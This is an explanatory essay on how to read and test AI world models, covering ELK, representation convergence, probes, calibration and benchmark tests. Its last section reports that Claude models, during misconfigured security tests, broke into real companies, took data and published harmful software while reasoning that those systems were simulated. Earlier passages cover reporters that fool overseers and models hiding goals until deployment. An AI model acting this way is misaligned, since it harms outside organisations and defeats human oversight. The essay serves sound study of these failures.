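| What the builder penalises | Why this might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translation gets more complex as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size |
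| Computing time | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning may be quick to simulate in all the training cases |
| Reliance on late stages of the predictor's computation | A translator can stop once it is clear that the diamond is gone, while a simulator needs the finished video | If the thief tampers with the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
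| Working with many different predictors | Translation depends on the details of one predictor | A simulator could check which predictor it is attached to, and answer with nonsense if it is the wrong one |
| Inconsistency across similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only where people could notice it | A reporter could learn to pass the consistency checks |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes for proposals that survived every counterexample listed so far. One prize went to a proposal based on continuity. Suppose a thief raises the fake screen in one second, then halves the time on each new attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer suddenly changes from "stolen" to "safe", although the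 tenth theft is almost identical to the ninth. A builder could therefore penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. But a small change in the activations need not mean a small change in the room. If the predictor stored facts as sentences, inserting "not" would be a tiny edit with a large effect, and an honest reporter's answer would have to change suddenly too.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, which is much weaker than evidence that it would fail. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks far from watertight, and Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for even the worst case.

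Later work has tried to avoid the need for a translation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay from cases where it forecasts a convincing fake. It proposes raising an alarm when the predictor makes a familiar prediction for an unfamiliar reason. The alarm would not require the predictor to have a concept of "diamond", but harmless novelties might also set it off.

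*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method for language models that varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model which quality applies. In use, the model is told to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. A breaker could object that the model might extrapolate to an extremely careful person watching the video, whom a perfect fake would still fool.

### Do capable systems end up with the same concepts?

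If the predictor represented the diamond much as people do, translation would be simple, and a penalty on complexity might be enough. The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to expect this similarity. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on certain compact summaries that are useful for prediction.

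Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that one agent's concept can be translated into another's under certain conditions. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose the observations are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, and Alice's variable Λ is that temperature. It meets two conditions:

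P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition, mediation, means that once we know the temperature, learning about one part of the gas doesn't help us predict the other. The second, redundancy, means that we can work out the temperature from either part alone. If Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, it must determine the temperature, because it has to contain all the information the two parts share. Redundancy is also necessary for a guaranteed translation, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, and X₁ alone would then have to determine Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for variables that meet the conditions approximately.

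The theorem helps the diamond's owner less than it seems to. Some sets of observations have no such variable. If the observations are two stretches of footage from a hacked camera, neither reveals where the diamond is, so its location fails the redundancy condition when the owner needs it. Other observations, such as the weight on the pedestal, might restore redundancy, unless the thief faked them too. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and that translation may be far too complicated to serve as a probe.

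Evidence from trained networks centres on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which four MIT researchers proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world behind their data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Minyoung Huh gave Wikipedia pictures to five vision models and the pictures' captions to 11 language models.

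We can compare two such models by their nearest neighbours. For a picture of a dog, we find the ten closest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions closest to the dog's caption in the language model. If four of those pictures have captions among those ten, the overlap is 0.4. Huh found that similarity rose steadily with capability. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, a former adviser to three of the four researchers, objects that these pictures and captions contained very similar information by design, unlike most data.

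Size can also make networks look more alike than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that activations with many numbers can match by chance when there are few examples. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score. The researchers shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data could produce.

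Across 204 pairs of models, a common measure of overall geometry had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability before the correction, and only 0.45 after it. The correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore match more closely in which things they place near one another, but there is little evidence that the distances match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a similar point by arranging the possible kinds of agreement in a lattice, with the hypothesis near the top and the overlap between neighbours near the bottom.

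Researchers still disagree about how significant this convergence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that matching structures need not represent the same things. The swapped code for "hall" and "kitchen" in the previous section is a simple example, since it has the same structure as the correct code.

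Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested simulators, which are closer to the predictor in the vault. They trained networks to predict what would happen in five simulated tasks, using the output of different vision networks as input. The predictors' neighbours mostly became more similar during training when the vision network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but not when it was an older type of network.

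The researchers then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with a small trained adapter between them. The best combination solved a maze in 90% of attempts and a task that involved getting past a wall in 62%. Another combination solved the maze in 74% but the wall task in only 2%, even though each original predictor solved the wall task more than half the time. So networks can become more alike by this measure and still be unable to use each other's activations.

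All these studies compare machines with other machines. To compare machines with people, researchers can ask both to choose the odd one out of three pictures. In a 2025 paper in Nature, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's choices to adjust a vision model, had the adjusted model label a much larger set of pictures, and trained other vision models on those labels. The retrained models agreed more with people about fine distinctions and broad categories, and they also learned new tasks better from a few examples. Such retraining changes a model's concepts rather than revealing the ones it already had, and a model can learn from people's choices only the distinctions that people make.

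Some concepts are probably safer to rely on than others. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that aliens under the same physics would have concepts of arithmetic and approximate objects. They would also share concepts such as chairs and promises if they studied Earth or learned from human data. On this view, a predictor trained only on camera footage would be more likely to have something like "diamond" than "theft", which depends on human ideas of ownership.

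### Would a readable world model be enough?

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people could make an advanced AI safe if they could fully read and edit its world model, even if its plans and goals stayed opaque. They could find the part of the model that represents the diamond and train the system to protect the diamond itself instead of a picture of it. They could also keep only the world model and build a new planner on top of it. The essay argues that the world model would be easier to read than the system's goals because many parts of the system have to use it, so it should have a consistent format. Anyone who worked out that format could read the whole model at once.

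The essay acknowledges some contrary evidence. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were there, but did not mention it when writing about Rome, even though it should have if it kept all its facts about Rome in one place. The essay explains this by suggesting that a unified world model may develop only in more capable systems. Othello-GPT offers the argument some support, although an Othello board is far simpler than Rome. Researchers could read the model's whole board with one linear code, even though a jumble of rules computed it.

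Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that a complete map of a network would be enough to understand it. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without gaining a meaningful understanding of it. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, whereas the essay relies on those concepts being similar.

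Christiano and colleagues also warn that even if people could check every predicted outcome and reward only the good ones, they might train a system that behaves well until deployment and then pursues other goals. A hand-written planner could avoid this problem, but they concede that writing one would require a better understanding of how such planners work.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

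Machines that outperform people are the most likely to have concepts that people lack. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues published a method for finding AlphaZero's concepts and teaching them to people. This work also became the final study in Schut's thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025).

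AlphaZero explores many lines of play before it moves. The researchers compared the activations along the line it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse line, z⁻. They looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, while keeping the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible so that it used few of the network's numbers. The resulting direction stands for something that was more present in the good plan than in the bad one. It comes without a name, and people can learn what it means only from positions that score highly on it.

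Many of these directions would be useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers applied two filters. To check novelty, they tested whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct a direction better than activations from human games. To check teachability, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and kept the direction if it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. The second filter removes directions that fit a few positions by accident.

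Four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title in classical, blitz or women's chess, then solved puzzles based on the selected concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the final round than in the first, though the size of the improvement varied.

With only four players and a small number of puzzles each, a few lucky answers could change the result a lot. All four received the same teaching, and no other group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, from easier puzzles in the last round, or from learning to expect strange moves. A grandmaster can also find the right move for a different reason from AlphaZero's. Even if the players did learn the concepts, they were among the best in the world, and a club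 player might have learned nothing from the same examples.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Grandmasters discussing a game use words such as "fork" and "pin", which save them from describing each pattern from scratch. Hewitt and colleagues propose that people coin new words for machine concepts too. They accept that a long description in existing words might work, but argue that it would be hard to combine with other ideas, whereas a word like "house" can form "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word would also discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept matches a familiar one. For example, "sentiment" is a natural label for the neuron that tracked whether Amazon reviewers were pleased, but it makes it easy to overlook how the network's concept differs from the human one.

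Their demonstration used Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a word to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contained the word. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaved exactly as before whenever the new word was absent.

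Two of the new words conveyed human concepts to the model, Gemma. The first asked for a response of a given length. Gemma never produced the requested length when the researchers asked it to "ensure" a response of, for example, 600 to 1,000 words, but it often did when they replaced "ensure" with the new word. The second word asked for variety, and the researchers tested it by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries about 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

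The researchers used a third word to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so that it came to mean roughly "good by Gemma's standards". When they used the word to ask for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused to give a recipe, although they had never trained the word in its negated form. Refusals were often among the responses Gemma scored lowest. On average, it scored the "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

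This is a modest result, and Hewitt and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They did not test whether people who used the word could learn to predict which responses Gemma would prefer. The word also has the same problem as the reporter. The researchers defined it by Gemma's scores, so it would miss any judgement that was in Gemma's activations but not in its scores.

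## How can a machine's model be checked against the world?

People who can read a machine's model still need to know whether it is right. The robot vacuum cleaner might be wrong about the flat in general, for example by treating the hall as leading to a room it doesn't reach. Or it might have the layout right but be wrong about where the chair is tonight. These errors need separate checks, because a machine can pass either check and fail the other. Testers look for general errors by trying the machine in many situations, especially unusual ones. To catch an error about the chair, they have to compare the model's current contents with current evidence about the room.

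### Routes through Manhattan

An early test of general knowledge used street directions. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the direction-giving models mentioned in the first section. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north, east". The trips came from real taxi rides in Manhattan, and the models never received a map.

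The models did very well on the usual measures. The next turn they rated most likely was legal almost 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips, and a linear probe on its activations identified the current intersection 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use an imaginary game to show why legal moves are weak evidence that a program has a model of the game. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

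A better test compares pairs of routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a model with a coherent map must allow the same continuations after both. The compression score is the share of pairs for which the model does so.

Now suppose the two routes end at different corners. A car can go north twice from either corner, but only a car from the first can then turn east, so "north, north, east" tells the corners apart. No shorter sequence does, so a test of the next turn alone would miss the difference. Distinction recall is the share of these distinguishing sequences that the model recognises. Distinction precision is the share of the distinctions the model makes that are real.

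| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

For the last two columns, the researchers replaced 1% or 10% of the model's turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Someone with a correct map would plan a new route. The models trained on shortest routes could rarely do so, while the one trained on random routes did well, presumably because its training included streets that efficient routes avoid.

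Even that model lacked a coherent map. The researchers reconstructed its map from thousands of routes it generated, adding a false street only when they couldn't trace a route without one. The result included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A model with the right map might still make occasional errors, so they also reconstructed a map from correct routes after changing turns at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

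A screen connected to the probe would have shown the car at the right corner most of the time, but passengers would have had no warning that the model was wrong about how the corners connect. Language models of the time had a similar weakness. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it accepted the same further statements after both sets only about a fifth of the time.

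### Planets without gravity

Another way to find out what a network has learned in general is to give it a new task and a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them, but it was Isaac Newton who explained them with a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

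F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers retrained the network briefly to predict this force. A network that already represented masses and distances should have learned the task from a few examples, but its predictions were poor. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance.

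To check that their method could find the law at all, the researchers applied the same steps to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities. They recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given the path of a planet with ten of the force values filled in, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

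*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original failure partly to how the network received positions. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated words, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

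Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how many previous positions they could use. With 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions less well. The network with the longer history made more accurate predictions.

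A tester looking only for Newton's force would have given a lower score to the network with the better predictions, although it had a usable model of another kind. That model is limited, because an ellipse fitted to past positions can't show what would happen if the sun became heavier. The simulated systems were simpler than the original ones, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so these results don't show what the 2025 network had learned.

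### Searching for broken rules

Balogh and Jelasity tested general knowledge more aggressively, using the 24 chess networks described earlier. They call a network sound if it never answers a legal sequence of moves with an illegal one. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so they wrote an opponent that searches for one. At each turn, it tries every legal move, runs the network on the result, and plays the move that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

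None of the networks was sound. Those trained on the largest sets of games had made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. Even at the lower rate, randomly scattered errors would cause an illegal move in only about 17% of games in which a network makes 75 moves (1 − 0.9975⁷⁵). Yet the opponent made a network trained on ten million random games break the rules in 97% of games. The errors must have been concentrated in positions that rarely come up in ordinary play but that a search can reach.

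A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more reliable, with failures in fewer than 40% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its moves were steering play back towards familiar positions, so they began new games with random legal moves. The failure rate rose to 67% after 20 such moves and 86% after 60. Many networks also became unreliable once a game was longer than any in their training data, although a game's length has almost no effect on which moves are legal.

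The chess search has a practical advantage over the taxi scores because it needs no threshold. The taxi scores count a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff, such as 1%, whereas a network that plays an illegal move has clearly failed. But the search can only disprove soundness, because if it finds no illegal move, a better opponent might still induce one.

### Good behaviour and a correct model can come apart

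A machine can behave perfectly without a model of the world. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses by looking up the list of moves in a table.

A wrong model can also be good enough for the task. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues took networks that predicted Othello moves and retrained them to output the whole board. Many of the boards had errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, so a network that has learned only to predict the next move can confuse them with little loss of accuracy. The confusion matters when someone asks a new question, such as which player has more discs.

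When the chess networks described earlier made illegal moves, those moves were often illegal on the decoded board too. Balogh and Jelasity compared two small changes to the final activation, one that would most improve the choice of move and one that would most improve the decoded board. The two changes were almost at right angles, so the choice of move and the decoded board relied on nearly separate parts of the activation. A Waymo car also failed to act on a correct picture when it detected flood water and drove on.

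The two kinds of mismatch harm different people. If a car models the road correctly but doesn't use that model to drive, its passengers are in danger. Scientists who hope to learn physics from a network are misled if its accurate predictions come from a false law.

### Does the current picture fit the situation?

A machine with excellent general knowledge can still be wrong about where a particular chair is. One way to catch such errors is to have the machine predict its next sensor reading and compare the prediction with the actual reading. Suppose a car predicts that a pedestrian will be 10.0 metres away in the next frame, with a typical error of 0.2 metres. A measurement of 10.1 metres is within the typical error, but 11.0 metres differs from the prediction by five times that amount. One error that large may come from a faulty reading, but several in the same direction suggest that the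 car's estimate of the pedestrian's speed is wrong. In Tempe, the Uber car repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay where she was, but each new measurement put her closer to its lane.

A model's predictions can be checked against the world even if people can't read the model. A predictor that works on activations, as in the JEPA family, can compare the activation it predicted with the one produced by the next frames. If the two didn't match, engineers would know that something was wrong, though they wouldn't yet know what it was.

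Prediction error also rises when the world becomes harder to predict. In Garg's simulated scientific studies, the networks' error was 12 to 15 times higher on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Part of the increase came from the data, because even the error of an ideal calculation that knew the hidden quantity would have grown nearly sixfold. The networks also got worse relative to that ideal, with their error going from within 3% of the ideal error to more than twice it.

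Some mistakes never show up as a failed prediction. The robot can keep a wrong map of a bedroom for weeks if it never goes in. In the diamond vault, if a network correctly predicts the fake video, its prediction will match the camera footage even though the diamond is gone.

Comparing two sensors can reveal errors. If the camera shows an empty road and the lidar measures a solid object 12 metres ahead, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down until it can determine which. The benefit depends on how often the sensors fail together. Suppose each misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian only 0.01% of the time. If half of each sensor's misses happen because heavy rain makes both fail at once, both miss the same pedestrian about 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often. Cross-checking would have done little in Tempe, where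 the sensors detected the woman but the software misjudged what she was and where she was going.

The machine can also raise an alarm when its input looks unlike its training data. A simple detector records the mean μ and the typical spread σ of each number in an activation during training. For a new activation z, it computes

d² = Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, with means of 2 and 0 and spreads of 1 and 0.1. The activation (4, 0) has a d² of 2² + 0² = 4. The activation (3, 0.5) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but its d² is 1² + 5² = 26, because the second number rarely varies that much. Engineers can flag any input whose d² would fall in the top 1% for familiar inputs. More careful versions also account for numbers that rise and fall together. Engineers can also train several networks on the same data and flag inputs on which they disagree.

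These detectors check whether the input is unusual, not whether the model is accurate. A Christmas tree might set off the alarm even if the robot steers around it perfectly. If someone moved a chair two metres, the alarm wouldn't go off, because the chair would look ordinary, but the floor plan would be wrong. Still, the chess networks failed more often after unfamiliar openings, which is a reason for caution when an alarm does go off.

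### Calibration

If a machine states how confident it is, people can check those figures too. A machine is calibrated if the statements it makes with 90% confidence are true 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a robot makes 100 statements such as "the doorway is clear", each with 90% confidence, and a person checks them and finds that 70 are true. The robot is overconfident by 20 percentage points and makes three times as many errors as its stated confidence implies.

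Bad luck is not a plausible explanation. If each statement had a 90% chance of being true, we would expect 90 true statements, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. The actual result is nearly seven standard deviations lower. Seven true statements out of ten would be much weaker evidence, because a calibrated robot would do that badly about 7% of the time. Both calculations assume the errors are independent. A hundred statements about the same doorway within one minute could all be wrong for the same reason, so they would provide little more evidence than a single statement.

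Testers often average the gap between confidence and accuracy over all confidence levels. Suppose the robot also made 300 statements with 60% confidence, of which 180 were true. The gap at that level is zero, so the average gap is (100 × 20 + 300 × 0) / 400 = 5 points. This average looks acceptable even though the robot is overconfident by 20 points in the statements that people are most likely to act on.

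Engineers can correct the figures by having the robot report 70% whenever it would have reported 90%. The correction works only while conditions resemble those of the test, and it doesn't show which 30 statements are false. Calibrated figures can also be uninformative. If 70% of a robot's statements were true and it reported 70% for every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its figures would give no reason to trust one statement more than another.

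### Probes for truth

Language models make most of their statements without giving a confidence level. Researchers have tried to read a similar signal from the models' activations by training a probe on statements already known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Such a truth probe would be most useful on topics where nobody has labelled any statements, so the main question is how well it works on topics it wasn't trained on. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

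A small change in wording can make a truth probe fail. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple sentences about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the early layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes ranked false sentences above true ones nearly every time, with an AUROC close to 0. Probes in the middle layers worked well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had suggested that success on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the probe, and evidently it also depends on the layer.

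Probes had more lasting trouble with harder statements. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the first probe had missed information that was there. Probes for arithmetic also did much worse when a sum had two or three steps. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer these questions, so in the hardest cases the models may have held little information for a probe to find.

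Results conflict on whether probes work across topics. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes carried over between sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed on biology and mathematics. A probe trained on six sets of questions did not work well on the seventh.

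Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, had more success with statements. Their probes carried over well among five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). But the probes did little better than chance, at about 0.55, when the model was sycophantic, abandoning its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise and gave a wrong one. They did equally badly when the model was told to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke its instructions.

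A single probe trained on all of these cases together worked on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction for truth exists, and that probes trained on one kind of truth pick up a mixture of general and specific signals. This is only partly reassuring, because a monitor will have to detect kinds of falsehood that were missing from its training data, and the probes failed on such cases. The general direction may also have little influence on what the model does. Pushing activations along it made answers slightly worse, while pushing along the specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers.

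Some of the probes' apparent successes can be explained by patterns in the text. Garg found that a classifier could reach 97% to 99% accuracy on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, using only short fragments of the text. A probe that does equally well on those statements therefore proves little. Transfer between topics is better evidence. A text classifier trained on the number statements did no better than guessing on Spanish–English translations, whereas the published truth probes got 97% right.

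Even if it generalizes well, a truth probe measures what the model represents as true, which is its belief in a loose sense. If a model learned from outdated text that a former prime minister is still in office, a perfect probe would label that claim "true". These beliefs also shift with context. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stefan Schouten and others in which adding a premise before a statement changed the probe's output, although the facts were the same. A truth probe can therefore help catch a model asserting something it represents as false, but someone has to check the claim against the world to find out whether the model's belief is mistaken.

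### A wrong model or a wrong reading?

In the first section's example, a robot is in the kitchen but its readout shows it in the hall. The error could lie in the network or in the probe, and how the robot steers can help show which.

| Readout | How the robot steers | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | As if in the hall | The model has the wrong position |
| Hall | As if in the kitchen | The probe has misread the model, or the steering uses another record |
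| Kitchen | As if in the hall | The steering ignores a correct position |

An intervention makes the clue more reliable. If the robot steers correctly after an engineer edits the activation to represent "kitchen", the model was wrong and the robot was using it to steer.

The reading method also needs a test on a case with a known answer. The orbit researchers recovered Newton's law from a predictor that had the true masses and positions, and the taxi researchers drew a recognisable map from correct routes with random errors. If either test had failed, the strange formulas and impossible streets might have come from the method rather than the models. But researchers can use a method that passes such a test and still look for the wrong thing. Those who search a network for Newton's force may also need to search for Kepler's ellipses, just as those who studied Othello-GPT had to replace "black"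 and "white" with "mine" and "yours".

A readout can also get worse because the input has become less informative, as it did in Garg's simulated studies. If the robot's lens is dirty, retraining the network or the probe would waste effort.

Correct readings need checking too, because they may reflect the input rather than the model. Garg re-examined the probes behind the prototype dashboard that displays a chatbot's representation of its user. The probes had identified attributes such as age and education with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a simple classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%, because the conversations had been written to reveal those attributes. The dashboard could be right about nearly every user in such a test even if the chatbot had no representation of them. A fairer test would use conversations whose wording alone doesn't reveal the attributes.

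## Can investigators tell whether a model believed its situation was real?

A language model's picture of the world can include its own situation, such as whether the computers it can reach are real or part of a test. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, in some cases while writing that those systems were simulated. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Investigators had to work out from the records whether the models had believed what they wrote.

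### How Anthropic's account changed

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left them connected to the internet. Anthropic began checking its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a sealed test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

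This first account mostly accepted the models' own statements about what they believed. Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and called that belief arguably reasonable. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend.

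By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its mind, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it named two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness. It published the full analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September. There it conceded that the July account had relied too heavily on the models' own statements, and it added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. To look for others, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

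| Model | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, could not abort the task, and broke into an outsider's system | Used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and took user data | Lost access, in the run studied most closely |
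| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into one company's database | Session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the test environment shut it down, and broke into an unrelated company's system | Recognised the company as real and stopped |

### What each explanation predicts

If a model attacks a real company while writing that the company is simulated, it may be sincerely mistaken, it may suspect the truth and carry on, or it may have argued itself into the belief that lets it continue. Anthropic first called this last possibility "motivated reasoning" and later "biased reasoning".

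| Explanation | If investigators add evidence that the systems are real | What the activations should show |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | The model changes its mind and stops | The same belief as the text |
| Suspicion | The model carries on, whatever it writes | Signs of "real" where the text says "simulated" |
| Convenient reasoning | The model explains the evidence away until it leaves no room for doubt | Possibly the same belief as the text, or signs of building an excuse |

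Anthropic could restart a model from any point in the record, change what it had seen, and count what the model did next. It also read the models' written reasoning, interrupted the replays with questions, and examined activations with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers most because researchers have the most experience with them. That is a little uncomfortable, since written reasoning misled Anthropic in July.

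### Claude Mythos 5

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. After that, it treated most new evidence as part of the simulation. Its reasoning described 72% of the results this way, did not address the question for 27%, and clearly identified only 1% as signs of the real internet. When researchers showed the same results one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them probably real.

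This comparison is less damning than it looks, because the copies had not seen the earlier context, in which Anthropic had said that there was no internet access. A model that trusted this statement should have needed more evidence that the internet was real, but not an unlimited amount. Suppose it began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result was twice as likely on the real internet. Ten independent results would multiply the odds for "real" by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and make the two possibilities about equally likely. The results were not fully independent, because a good enough copy of the internet would produce all of them. But people who set exercises have little reason to build such a copy, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

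Mythos 5's answers to questions also changed as it worked. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of replies that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero. The figure then rose to about 40% when the system replaced the earlier transcript, which had grown too long, with a summary. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the change must have come from the text in its context. The wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of replies when the question was described as a private note and in 13% otherwise.

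The reruns give the best evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, researchers inserted signs that the network was real. With those signs, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Li and colleagues would call a world model causal only if changing it changed the behaviour, and by that standard the belief Mythos 5 stated was not causal.

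When told plainly that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. So some of what looks like a settled belief may just be the model continuing what it was already doing.

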